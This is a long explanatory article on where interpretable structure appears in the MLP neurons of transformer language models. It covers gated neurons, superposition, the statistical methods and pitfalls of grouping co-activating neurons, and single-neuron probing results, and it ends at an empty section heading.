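# Where interpretable structure appears in the MLP neurons of language models, from the first layer to the last

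## MLP neurons, and what it means for structure to appear at a depth

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, with a dozen layers in a small model and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part is also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and it contains thousands of internal units called neurons. Some neurons activate on inputs that a person can describe in a few words, such as text in one language, while others activate on inputs that seem unrelated to one another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, have long asked which layers contain the describable neurons.

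### How a layer reads and writes

At the bottom of the stack each token gets a vector of numbers, its embedding. Every layer then adds something to that vector, and no layer replaces it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers around this running sum, which they call the residual stream. To "read" from the stream is to apply a linear projection to it. To "write" is to add a vector back in. Leaving out a normalisation step before each read, a layer does this to the stream x of one token:

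x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention also reads the streams of earlier tokens, while the MLP reads only x′. After the last layer, a final matrix compares the stream with one vector per vocabulary token, and the resulting scores give the prediction. Not every model family runs attention before the MLP. Pythia models compute both in parallel from x (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). The input to a layer 6 neuron has therefore passed through one fewer attention step in a Pythia model than in GPT-2.

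Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a neuron in layer 20 takes as input the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the nineteen layers below it. It may depend on layer 19's output, or it may respond to the raw token almost as if it were in layer 1. Depth therefore sets only an upper limit on the computation behind a neuron's activation. The stream also combines the outputs of far more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 about a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have added to the stream.

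### The MLP as a sum over neurons

Each neuron has a vector of input weights r and a vector of output weights o, both as long as the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole layer as a sum over its neurons. In slightly simpler notation:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ oᵢ, where aᵢ = f(rᵢ · x)

The dot product rᵢ · x measures how far the stream points in the direction of the neuron's input weights. The function f is a fixed curve that mostly suppresses negative values. ReLU sets them to zero, and GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. The result aᵢ is the neuron's activation, a single number that scales the output vector oᵢ that the neuron adds to the stream. Training fixes rᵢ and oᵢ, so only the activation changes from one token to the next.

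A neuron here is a coordinate in the middle of the MLP, before the output weights combine the neurons. Some older comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead and also called them neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about a hundredth as many units to account for a behaviour when they used the activations rather than the output coordinates.

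GPT-2 and Pythia, which much of the older research on neurons uses, have the plain neurons just described. Most newer models have gated neurons, which go back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. A gated neuron has a second input vector, the gate g, and multiplies two readings:

aᵢ = f(gᵢ · x) × (rᵢ · x)

The layer is called GEGLU if f is GELU, and SwiGLU if f is Swish, a similar curve that dips slightly below zero before it rises. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the models the same size. The gated versions predicted held-out text better, but Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement. Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi models use SwiGLU and Gemma models use GEGLU, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze,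 2025).

Gating changes what it means for a neuron to be active. A plain neuron is either on or roughly off. A gated neuron can be strongly positive, and add its output vector, or strongly negative, and subtract it. Write G and R for the two readings. When G is large, f(G) is close to G, and the activation is close to

G × R = ¼ [(G + R)² − (G − R)²]

so the largest positive activations come from inputs along g + r and the largest negative ones from inputs along g − r. These are different directions, and they can have different meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count each gated neuron as two units, one per sign. Which sign is "positive" is itself arbitrary, because flipping both r and o leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze note. Anyone who labels a gated neuron from its highest activations alone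 has looked at half of it.

### Why a single neuron might mean something

There is no obvious reason why one coordinate of a long vector should correspond to anything. If the MLP had no curve f, only two matrices in a row, one could rotate the vector between them by any amount and build the reverse rotation into the second matrix. The outputs would be exactly the same but the "neurons" would be completely different, so naming them would be pointless.

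The curve breaks this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. If two neurons have readings (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the readings by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the network's behaviour depends on the axes along which it applies ReLU. Researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis. This encourages features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, to line up with the neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

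The residual stream has no such curve, and its coordinates are arbitrary in theory but not entirely so in practice. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) traced extreme values in a few stream coordinates to the training process. They identified Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately, as the most likely cause. The case for studying single coordinates is much stronger for MLP neurons because it rests on the architecture.

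### Why many neurons resist a name

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one nameable feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron, in a small one-layer model, that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which have no obvious feature in common.

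The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread over several shared neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

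The pentagon fits five features into two dimensions, but they interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully present, a reading of its neighbour shows 0.31 instead of zero. A threshold can filter that out. But if the features on both sides of an absent one are present together, the false reading doubles to 0.62 and is harder to filter. The arrangement works well only if such coincidences are rare, which is why sparsity matters. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime with a chain of inequalities: the number of features active at once is much smaller than the number of neurons, which is much smaller than the number of features,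 which is smaller than the number of possible feature combinations. Because there are more features than neurons, the features cannot each have a neuron of their own.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common features, each followed by its own token, and a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the correct token. If the neuron fires only on the first feature, the model can predict that feature's token with certainty, but must otherwise give each of the other three tokens a probability of ⅓, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires on the first two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69.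 Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition. So a layer full of polysemantic neurons doesn't show that features are packed into shared directions.

Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic also depends on which of its activations are examined. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as coherent as learned features when only the strongest activations were sampled, but clearly less coherent when weaker ones were included.

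"Learned features" here means the output of tools that researchers built to get around polysemantic neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, wider network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active units, which researchers hope are each monosemantic. A transcoder has the same shape but learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the whole MLP. Unlike neurons, the features from both tools depend on the tool's own training as well as on the model under study.

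### Three meanings of "interpretable structure"

In the simplest sense, interpretable structure is a single neuron that activates on something we can name, such as French text, and on little else. The evidence is a set of inputs that activate the neuron and a description that fits them.

A group of neurons can also have a function that none of its members has alone. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that map a city to its state, an unstated intermediate step in naming the state's capital. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite earlier work on a set of 28 neurons that handles addition in layer 18 of a model from the same family. Individual neurons in such a group may look polysemantic even when the group's role is clear, so counting the neurons that can be named individually could miss that role completely.

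The last sense concerns weights. Gerstner and Schütze compute the cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output weights, which is near 1 if the neuron adds more of the direction it detects and near −1 if it removes that direction. If most neurons in a layer tend to add to the directions they detect, or most tend to remove them, the layer has structure that a person can understand without running text through the model or knowing what any of the neurons responds to.

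A layer can have interpretable structure in one of these senses but not in another, so a claim that "interpretable structure appears in the middle layers" is close to meaningless unless the reader knows which sense the author measured.

### Depth, training time and relative depth

"Emerge" is also ambiguous. It can mean that something is absent in layer 3 of a finished model and present in layer 15, or that it is absent early in training and present later. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case of emergence in training. It compares pairs of Pythia models that differ only in random seed and data order, and measures how much better individual coordinates of the residual stream match across the pair than randomly rotated coordinates do. The advantage was close to zero before training and grew over 29 checkpoints,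 mostly late in the run. But each value is an average over layers a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the way up the stack, so the curve doesn't show how the advantage varies with depth. Depth profiles, which plot a measurement against layer, come from a finished model, so they don't show whether its first layer settled early or late in training.

Comparing depth profiles across models requires a common scale, usually relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers. Layer 6 of a 12-layer model and layer 16 of a 32-layer model both have a relative depth of 0.5. The addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, have a relative depth of 0.56, or 0.59 if the layers are numbered from zero, as they often are.

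Comparing models by relative depth assumes that each stage of processing takes up the same fraction of the layers in a deeper model as in a shallower one, which may be false. If joining word pieces into words always takes the first two layers, it ends at a relative depth of 0.17 in a 12-layer model and 0.06 in a 32-layer one, so a plot against relative depth will show a difference even though the models do the same thing. Absolute position can be the better guide for the first and last few layers.

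### Three hypotheses and the profiles they predict

One hypothesis is that certain layers do certain jobs, and interpretable structure is concentrated in the layers that do the relevant job. Gerstner and Schütze link their results to a similar picture, in which inference passes through distinct stages. If the hypothesis is right, the amount of interpretable structure should peak or change sharply at some depth, and should do so at about the same relative depth in other models. A peak in only one model could be an accident of its training.

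The rival hypothesis, gradual build-up, is that the residual stream holds a running prediction of the next token and every layer improves it a little. If so, the profile should slope smoothly, with only small differences between adjacent layers.

The data can easily make a gradual change look abrupt, or an abrupt one look gradual. Measurements at four depths cannot distinguish the two. Averages can hide abrupt changes, because if a hundred kinds of neuron each appear suddenly but at different layers, their total rises smoothly. Cut-offs can make a gradual change look abrupt. If a study counts only neurons that score above 0.7 on some measure, a modest, steady rise in the typical score can push a large share of neurons past 0.7 within a few layers, making the count jump.

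A third hypothesis is that different kinds of structure are distributed differently across layers, so there is no single depth at which structure appears. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave an early reason to think so. It described early-layer features that assemble raw tokens into meanings, more abstract features in the middle layers, and late features that turn abstractions back into tokens. If that holds generally, neurons tied to particular tokens should be common in early and late layers, and neurons for abstract topics should be most common in the middle. The total number of nameable neurons per layer might then change little with depth.

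This hypothesis is the easiest of the three to defend, but the support for it can be weak, because almost any set of curves is compatible with "it varies". It becomes testable only when it specifies a profile for each kind of structure and the same measurement reproduces that profile in models from other families.

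## How co-activation, similarity and grouping are computed

The measured pattern of neuron groups across layers depends on how the similarity between two neurons is scored and how those scores are used to form groups. Either choice can produce a trend across layers that is unrelated to interpretable structure.

### Scoring a pair of neurons

Suppose we run a model over T tokens and record the activation aᵢ(t) of neuron i on each token t. The most common score is the Pearson correlation. If dᵢ(t) is the difference between aᵢ(t) and the neuron's average activation, then

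corr(i, j) = Σₜ dᵢ(t) dⱼ(t) / √( Σₜ dᵢ(t)² × Σₜ dⱼ(t)² )

The correlation between two activations is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The Jaccard overlap ignores the strength of activations. It needs a threshold above which a neuron counts as firing. If Sᵢ is the set of tokens on which neuron i fires, then

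J(i, j) = |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ|

Jaccard is easy to read but makes no allowance for chance. Take a text of eight tokens and four neurons that are either on (1) or off (0). Neuron A fires on tokens 1 to 3 and B on tokens 2 to 4. Neuron C fires on everything except token 8, and D on everything except token 1. If nᵢ is the number of tokens on which neuron i fires and nᵢⱼ the number it shares with neuron j, the correlation of on/off neurons simplifies to

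corr(i, j) = (T nᵢⱼ − nᵢnⱼ) / √( nᵢ(T − nᵢ) × nⱼ(T − nⱼ) )

This is (8×2 − 3×3) / (3×5) = 7/15 for A and B, and (8×6 − 7×7) / (7×1) = −1/7 for C and D.

| Pair | Tokens each fires on | Tokens shared | Shared by chance (nᵢnⱼ/T) | Jaccard | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2 | 1.125 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| C and D | 7 | 6 | 6.125 | 0.75 | −0.14 |

C and D each fire on seven of the eight tokens, so they must share at least six. They share only six, yet their Jaccard similarity is higher than the other pair's.

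Two independent neurons that each fire on a fraction p of tokens have an expected Jaccard overlap of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.03 at a firing rate of 5% and 0.11 at 20%. If neurons fire more often in later layers, Jaccard overlap therefore rises with depth even when the neurons within each layer are independent.

Correlation removes this effect but can understate how strongly two neurons are related. If one neuron fires on 1% of tokens and another on 10%, their correlation cannot exceed 0.30, even if the second fires every time the first does. If two neurons each fire on 1% of tokens and never together, their correlation is only −0.01, so rare neurons that exclude each other look nearly unrelated.

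Cosine similarity compares weights and needs no text. For input weights rᵢ and rⱼ it is

cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) = rᵢ · rⱼ / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖)

If the residual stream x varied equally in every direction, this cosine would equal the correlation between the readings rᵢ · x and rⱼ · x. Because x varies more in some directions than in others, neurons with perpendicular input weights can still have correlated readings. Similar input weights suggest that two neurons co-activate, but confirming this requires measuring their activations.

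The last score compares sets of neurons. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, ranked the neurons of a layer by how well their activations predicted a labelled distinction, such as which of two senses a word had. They took the top k neurons for each of two distinctions and computed

overlap = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / k

Two random sets of k neurons from a layer of N share, on average, a fraction k/N of their neurons. The team used the top 1% of neurons, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.01, and their untrained models had an overlap of about 0.01.

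### Cutting a layer into experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides its MLP layers into blocks of neurons, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to divide an ordinary MLP into such blocks after training. They worked mainly with T5, a Google model with ReLU neurons, in which most inputs activated less than 10% of the neurons. If neurons that fire together are in the same block, the model can skip most blocks with little loss in performance.

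One of their two methods clusters the input weights with balanced k-means:

1. Choose k starting points, the centres, in the space of input weights.
2. Assign every neuron to a centre, keeping the total squared distance as small as possible while giving each centre the same number of neurons.
3. Move each centre to the average of its neurons.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

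The other method starts from activations. It links every pair of neurons in a layer with a weight

wᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(t) aⱼ(t), summed over the tokens on which both are active

and cuts the resulting graph so that as little weight as possible crosses between blocks. The algorithm first merges strongly linked neurons into "super neurons", which makes the graph small. It then splits the graph in two, swaps super neurons between the halves as long as this improves the cut, and splits again until there are k parts. Finally it unpacks the super neurons and swaps individual neurons in the same way.

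Gated neurons have two sets of input weights, so clustering them by input weights requires choosing which set to use. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) clusters the gate weights and splits the other two matrices into the same groups.

Both methods give every block the same size (32 neurons in the T5 experiments) because equal blocks run faster in parallel, but there is no reason to expect the model's natural groups, if it has any, to be equal in size. Both methods also return exactly k blocks for any input, including pure noise. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024), which splits each MLP layer of Mistral into 128 clusters, therefore does the same to a randomly initialised copy for comparison.

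### Communities and the modularity score

Community detection leaves the sizes of the groups open. It takes a graph of linked neurons and looks for groups with more link weight inside them than one would expect. The usual measure is modularity:

Q = (1/2W) Σᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2W) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here kᵢ is the total weight of neuron i's links, W is the total weight of all links, and δ is 1 if neurons i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2W is the weight we would expect between i and j if the links were placed at random while each neuron's total link weight stayed the same.

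For example, two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in total, each with weight 1 here. If each triangle is its own group, each group contains 3/7 of the links and half of the link ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (1/2)² ≈ 0.18, and Q ≈ 0.36. If all six nodes form one group, Q is 1 − 1 = 0.

Thousands of neurons can be grouped in too many ways to try them all, so algorithms search step by step. The Louvain algorithm starts with each node in its own group and moves nodes one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises Q most. When no move raises Q, it treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. The Leiden algorithm adds a step that prevents groups whose members are poorly connected to one another.

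The highest Q that any grouping of a graph achieves is at least 0 and always below 1, as McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) note in *Modularity and random graphs*. Researchers sometimes take a value above 0.25 or 0.3 as evidence of modular structure, a habit that *Communities and bottlenecks* (2012) mentions with a warning. Random graphs can score that high too, because the search picks the best of an enormous number of groupings and some will fit the noise. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* therefore argues for always comparing Q with its value in a random graph. The recipe in *Community detection in graphs* (2009) is to rewire the links at random many times, maximise Q each time, and compute

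z = (Q − average Q of the rewired graphs) / (their standard deviation)

*Community detection in networks* (2016) reports that the scores of rewired graphs don't follow a normal distribution, so a z-score of 3 doesn't have the probability it would have under one. Counting how many rewired graphs score at least as high as the real one is safer.

Rewiring is the wrong baseline if the link weights are correlations. *Community detection for correlation matrices* (MacMahon and Garlaschelli, 2013) showed that the expected term in Q for a pair of units is then the product of their correlations with the sum of all units, which isn't the value expected if the units were independent. Suppose 90 neurons correlate perfectly with one another, 10 others do the same, and the two groups are unrelated. For a pair in the large group, Q's expected correlation is 90²/(90² + 10²) = 0.99, so a perfect correlation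 counts as an excess of only 0.01. For a pair in the small group, the excess is 0.99. This bias tends to worsen as the groups become more unequal, until one group contains nearly everything.

They fix this by replacing the expected term with one suited to correlations, which in the simplest case is zero for every pair of different neurons. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) lists several such replacements, which differ in what counts as background.

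Modularity also misses small groups in large graphs. Merging two groups raises Q whenever the weight between them exceeds K₁K₂/2W, where K₁ and K₂ are the groups' total link weights. As the graph grows, W grows and this threshold falls, until a single link is enough to merge two obviously separate groups.

An alternative objective, the Constant Potts Model, does not depend on W. A group raises the score only if the average link weight between its members exceeds a fixed number γ, which the user has to choose. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, combined this objective with the Leiden algorithm to group neurons from 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran six values of γ and pooled the groups, because no single value suited every mechanism.

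### Groups that share neurons

Experts and communities, as described so far, put each neuron in one group. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation doesn't have that restriction. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, arrange a layer's activations in a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token, and look for two smaller matrices such that

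A ≈ ZY, with every entry of Y zero or positive

Each of the k columns of Z is a group, with one weight per neuron. The matching row of Y gives that group's strength on every token, and so shows directly which tokens define the group.

The algorithm starts from random values and alternates between two updates. The first holds Y fixed and sets Z to the ordinary least-squares fit, Z = AYᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹. The second holds Z fixed and multiplies each entry of Y by a nonnegative factor that improves the fit, so no entry can change sign. To keep the groups small, the algorithm sets all but the largest few percent of the weights (by absolute value) in each column of Z to zero.

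The weights in Z can be negative, which suits neurons whose activations can be negative. The values in Y cannot be negative, so a pattern and its exact opposite need two separate groups. This helps with gated neurons, whose positive and negative activations can mean different things. The user must again choose k in advance, and Shafran and colleagues tested values from 100 to 400.

### Comparing two groupings

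Most of these algorithms start from random values, so a sensible first check is to run them twice and see whether the groups agree. The adjusted Rand index does this for groupings in which each neuron has one group. Let M be the number of pairs of neurons, P₁ and P₂ the numbers of pairs that share a group in the first and second grouping, and P the number that share a group in both. Then

ARI = (P − P₁P₂/M) / ( ½(P₁ + P₂) − P₁P₂/M )

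Identical groupings score 1, and random groupings with the same group sizes score 0 on average. The index can be low even when most neurons stay in the same group. If eight neurons are divided into two groups of four and one neuron from each group is swapped, six stay where they were, but the index falls to 0.125. Here P is 6, P₁ and P₂ are both 12, and M is 28.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses Louvain to group GPT-2's attention heads rather than its neurons. Ten runs gave nearly the same modularity, between 0.264 and 0.285. The adjusted Rand index between the first run and the other nine averaged 0.84 but fell as low as 0.67, so runs with almost equal modularity can still differ in which heads they group together.

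The index can only compare groupings of the same neurons, such as those from two runs on one layer or from two halves of a corpus. It cannot compare a grouping of layer 5 with one of layer 6, because neuron 100 in one layer does not correspond to neuron 100 in the other.

### What chance alone would give

Three null baselines recur in this literature, and each removes something different.

The first control shuffles each neuron's activations across tokens, independently of the other neurons. Each neuron keeps its firing rate and range of activation strengths, but any remaining co-activation is due to chance. MacMahon and Garlaschelli shuffled daily stock returns in the same way and got the pattern that theory predicts for unrelated series.

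The second keeps the activations and replaces the groups with random ones of equal size. This can show that a result depends very little on the grouping, even when it seems to depend on it. With an ideal choice of blocks for each input, Zhang, Lin and colleagues kept 20% of the neurons in T5-Large and scored 89.1% on a test of sentence inference, against 89.5% for the full model. Random blocks scored 87.3%. The gap was wider with a trained selector, which would be used in practice: the original blocks scored 87.5% and random blocks 84.1%. The grouping therefore did help, but the model kept most of its accuracy mainly because few neurons are active at a time.

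The third baseline is an untrained model with the same architecture, which reveals structure that comes from the architecture itself. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, grouped residual stream coordinates by their correlations and tested whether the groups accounted for how a layer transforms small changes in its input. In all 32 layers of the untrained OLMo 3 7B, these groups did better than random groups of the same sizes, and by a wider margin than in any trained model. Doing better than random groups is therefore no evidence that the model learned the grouping.

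Comparing with an untrained model isn't enough by itself either. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues counted the experts in T5 that contained significantly more neurons specialised in word senses than an even spread would give. The share was 34% with MoEfication's groups, 25% with random groups in the same trained model, and 2% with random groups in an untrained model, so most of the gap between 34% and 2% was there without MoEfication's grouping. The same neurons tended to be good at many word-sense distinctions, so any group that happened to contain a few of them passed the test.

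Jaccard is a poor choice for comparisons with an untrained model, which would appear to have far more co-activation because its neurons fire more often. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report a firing rate of around 50% for an untrained model, which gives unrelated neurons an overlap of 0.33. The average rate in the largest pre-trained T5 they tested was 1.5%, which gives a chance overlap below 0.01.

### Six ways to get a false depth profile

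A dead neuron, one that never fires on the test corpus, has no variance, so its correlation with any other neuron is zero divided by zero. If the software replaces the result with 0, layers with many dead neurons get a lower average. If it drops these neurons, the average covers a smaller and perhaps unusual set. Nearly dead neurons cause a worse problem, because two that each fire once in a million tokens, on the same token, have a correlation of exactly 1 and an overlap about a thousand standard deviations above chance. Shuffling doesn't fix an undefined score, so the remedy is to require a minimum number of firings and report how many neurons in each layer meet it. Shilov and colleagues required at least five coincidences as well as a high z-score before they linked two neurons.

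The link weight in MoEfication multiplies raw activations, so a neuron that is always active has strong links to almost every other neuron, and a few such neurons can merge a layer into one large group. Shilov and colleagues had a similar problem when they counted how often two neurons were both important to a prediction. They replaced the raw counts with z-scores that adjust for how often each neuron was important overall, and removed 17 neurons that ranked among the most important on more than 20% of prompts.

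Correlation subtracts each neuron's average activation, but a shared influence can still make neurons correlate. In MacMahon and Garlaschelli's data on 445 stocks, one factor common to the whole market dominated the correlations. Anything that raises or lowers most activations in a layer together would have the same effect on correlations between neurons. Subtracting the common factor before grouping can expose the smaller groups, but there is more than one way to subtract it, and doing so may also remove some real structure. A shuffle test won't show whether a common factor is behind the correlations, because shuffling removes that factor along with every other source of correlation.

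A frequent token can make two neurons look strongly correlated. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a corpus, and two neurons both fire on it every time. On all other tokens, each fires 1% of the time, independently of the other. Their correlation is 0.83, entirely because of "the". If neurons in early layers follow the raw token more closely than later ones, co-activation will look strongest in the early layers. A stricter shuffle controls for this by exchanging a neuron's activations only between occurrences of the same token. Any correlation above this baseline must come from context. Giving every distinct token equal weight is a cruder alternative.

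*Signed activations.* Counting a gated neuron as firing only when its activation is positive ignores its negative activations, which may be larger in some layers than in others. Averaging correlations across a layer is also unreliable, because each neuron's sign is arbitrary and positive and negative correlations cancel. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) rescales each neuron to a common range and then takes absolute values. This avoids the sign problem but combines the two things a gated neuron may respond to. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep these separate by using two units per neuron. If flipping the signs of a random half of the neurons changes a score, that score depends on the arbitrary choice of sign.

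*Layer width.* The more neurons there are for a given number of tokens, the more structure appears by accident. MacMahon and Garlaschelli use a result from random matrix theory, which describes the correlations of completely unrelated series. With N series and T observations, the strongest pattern in the correlation matrix should have a strength (its largest eigenvalue) of about

(1 + √(N/T))²

For uncorrelated neurons, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix would be 1 without sampling noise. Noise raises it, and the effect is larger in wider layers. A Llama-3.1-8B layer has 14,336 neurons, so noise raises the eigenvalue to 3.4 with 20,000 tokens and to 1.25 with a million. Chance top-k overlap instead falls as layers get wider. With k fixed at 100, it is 0.033 in a layer of 3,072 neurons and 0.007 in one of 14,336. Layers within a model usually have the same width, so this mainly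 affects comparisons between models, but removing dead neurons can make the widths unequal. The safest procedure is to sample the same number of live neurons and tokens from every layer and shuffle that sample for the baseline.

Yu and colleagues sort neurons in Qwen2.5-7B into a fixed number of groups, k, and neither of their two scores can be compared across different values of k. The first score, average activation within groups, rose from 0.445 with 5 groups to 1.008 with 20, as smaller groups are almost always tighter. Ordinary k-means showed nearly the same rise, from 0.400 to 0.903. The second score, their full objective, multiplies the first by a term that rewards balanced sizes, to avoid one giant group, and it falls as k grows.

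Using the same k in every layer doesn't solve this. If layer 3 has 20 natural groups and layer 20 has 200, then k = 100 splits groups in layer 3 and merges them in layer 20, and this mismatch affects the profile. A better approach is to repeat the analysis over a wide range of k, subtract the score of random groups of equal size each time, and trust only the trends that hold across that range. Running the same clustering on shuffled activations gives a stricter baseline, because it also shows how tight a group the algorithm can form from noise.

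### Meaning and use

If a group passes all of these tests, its neurons are active together more often than chance, frequent tokens and the architecture can explain. The group still may not mean anything, because its neurons could all depend on position in the text or on some mixture of properties that no person would name. Establishing a meaning requires describing the group and testing that description on new text.

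Co-activation also doesn't show that the model uses the group. A neuron can fire strongly but write in a direction that later layers don't use or that another neuron cancels. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing neurons. They counted a prompt as explained if removing a group substantially changed the prediction and keeping the group while removing nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers preserved it. When they selected neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates each neuron's effect on the prediction, the resulting groups explained 9.9% of prompts. Groups selected by activation alone explained between 2.5% and 2.7%, and shuffled groups explained 2.9%.

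That baseline is demanding because the shuffled groups were made of neurons from groups that had already passed the test. The result shows only that activation-based groups explained predictions no better than random groups of influential neurons, not that activation-based groups are themselves random. Co-activation can also miss groups that the model uses. Two neurons that do the same job in different contexts, one in prose and one in code, never fire on the same token, so none of the activation scores in this section would group them together.

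## What single neurons respond to, layer by layer

The most direct way to look for interpretable structure is to collect the text that activates a single neuron and describe what that text has in common. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2021), annotators read the passages that most strongly activated individual neurons. They found mostly shallow patterns, such as shared words, in the lower layers and more patterns based on meaning in the upper layers. This became the standard picture, although it comes from one model and only from each neuron's strongest activations.

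Much of the later work was done in 2023 and 2024 on models that are now several generations old, but many current claims about which neurons appear in which layers are still based on it.

### Starting from a feature

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, instead started with features and looked for the neurons that track them. They labelled text for over 100 features in ten collections, including natural languages, programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people, such as their occupation. They then trained sparse probes, which are classifiers that predict the label from at most k neurons, on every layer of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a probe with k = 1 is accurate, a single neuron tracks the feature.

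Choosing the k neurons is the hard part. A layer of 8,192 neurons contains 34 million pairs and 92 billion triples, too many to try one by one. The procedure was roughly this:

1. Record every neuron's activation on the labelled tokens. If the feature belongs to a whole passage, such as its language, average the activations over the passage.
2. Keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between examples with the feature and examples without it.
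3. Train a probe on these neurons, drop those with the smallest coefficients, retrain, and repeat until k are left. For small k, an exact search can replace this step.
4. Fit a final probe to the chosen neurons and test it on new text.

The test score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct and recall R is the share of true examples that it finds. P and R are more informative separately. In Pythia 6.9B, a neuron in layer 8 activated on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles, so it had high recall and low precision. A neuron in layer 9 activated on most verbs but not on passive ones, so as a verb detector it had high precision and low recall. Both neurons respond to something grammatical, but neither matches the standard grammatical category. Both are in the first third of the model's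 32 layers.

### Phrases in the early layers

Language models process "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word means alone. A model therefore has to combine such tokens early on. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that do this for 21 such phrases, looking for ones that activate on the whole phrase but not when either word is paired with a different word.

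For each phrase, many neurons separated the two cases almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, though, the same neurons also activated on many unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model appeared specific to "prime factors" in the probe, but it also responded to "International Coven".

The "social security" case shows how a model can still use such neurons. Three neurons in the same early layer activated on the phrase but usually not when only one of its words was present. Each also activated on unrelated text, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". But the sum of the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else.

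For example, suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security" and 1.5 on some other phrase that differs for each neuron. No threshold on a single neuron can pick out "social security", because the neuron's other phrase activates it more. But the sum of the three activations is 3 on "social security" and only 1.5 on each of the other phrases, so a threshold of 2 on the sum works. The neurons need to have only this one trigger in common.

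This is superposition, and phrases suit it unusually well. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, too many for any layer to give each its own neuron. In the pentagon arrangement described earlier, false readings became serious when several features were present together. Only one two-token phrase can end at any given token, so the model can pack many of them into a few neurons with little interference. Gurnee and colleagues also found a sign of superposition in the weights, strongest in the first quarter of the layers.

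### Dead neurons and token detectors

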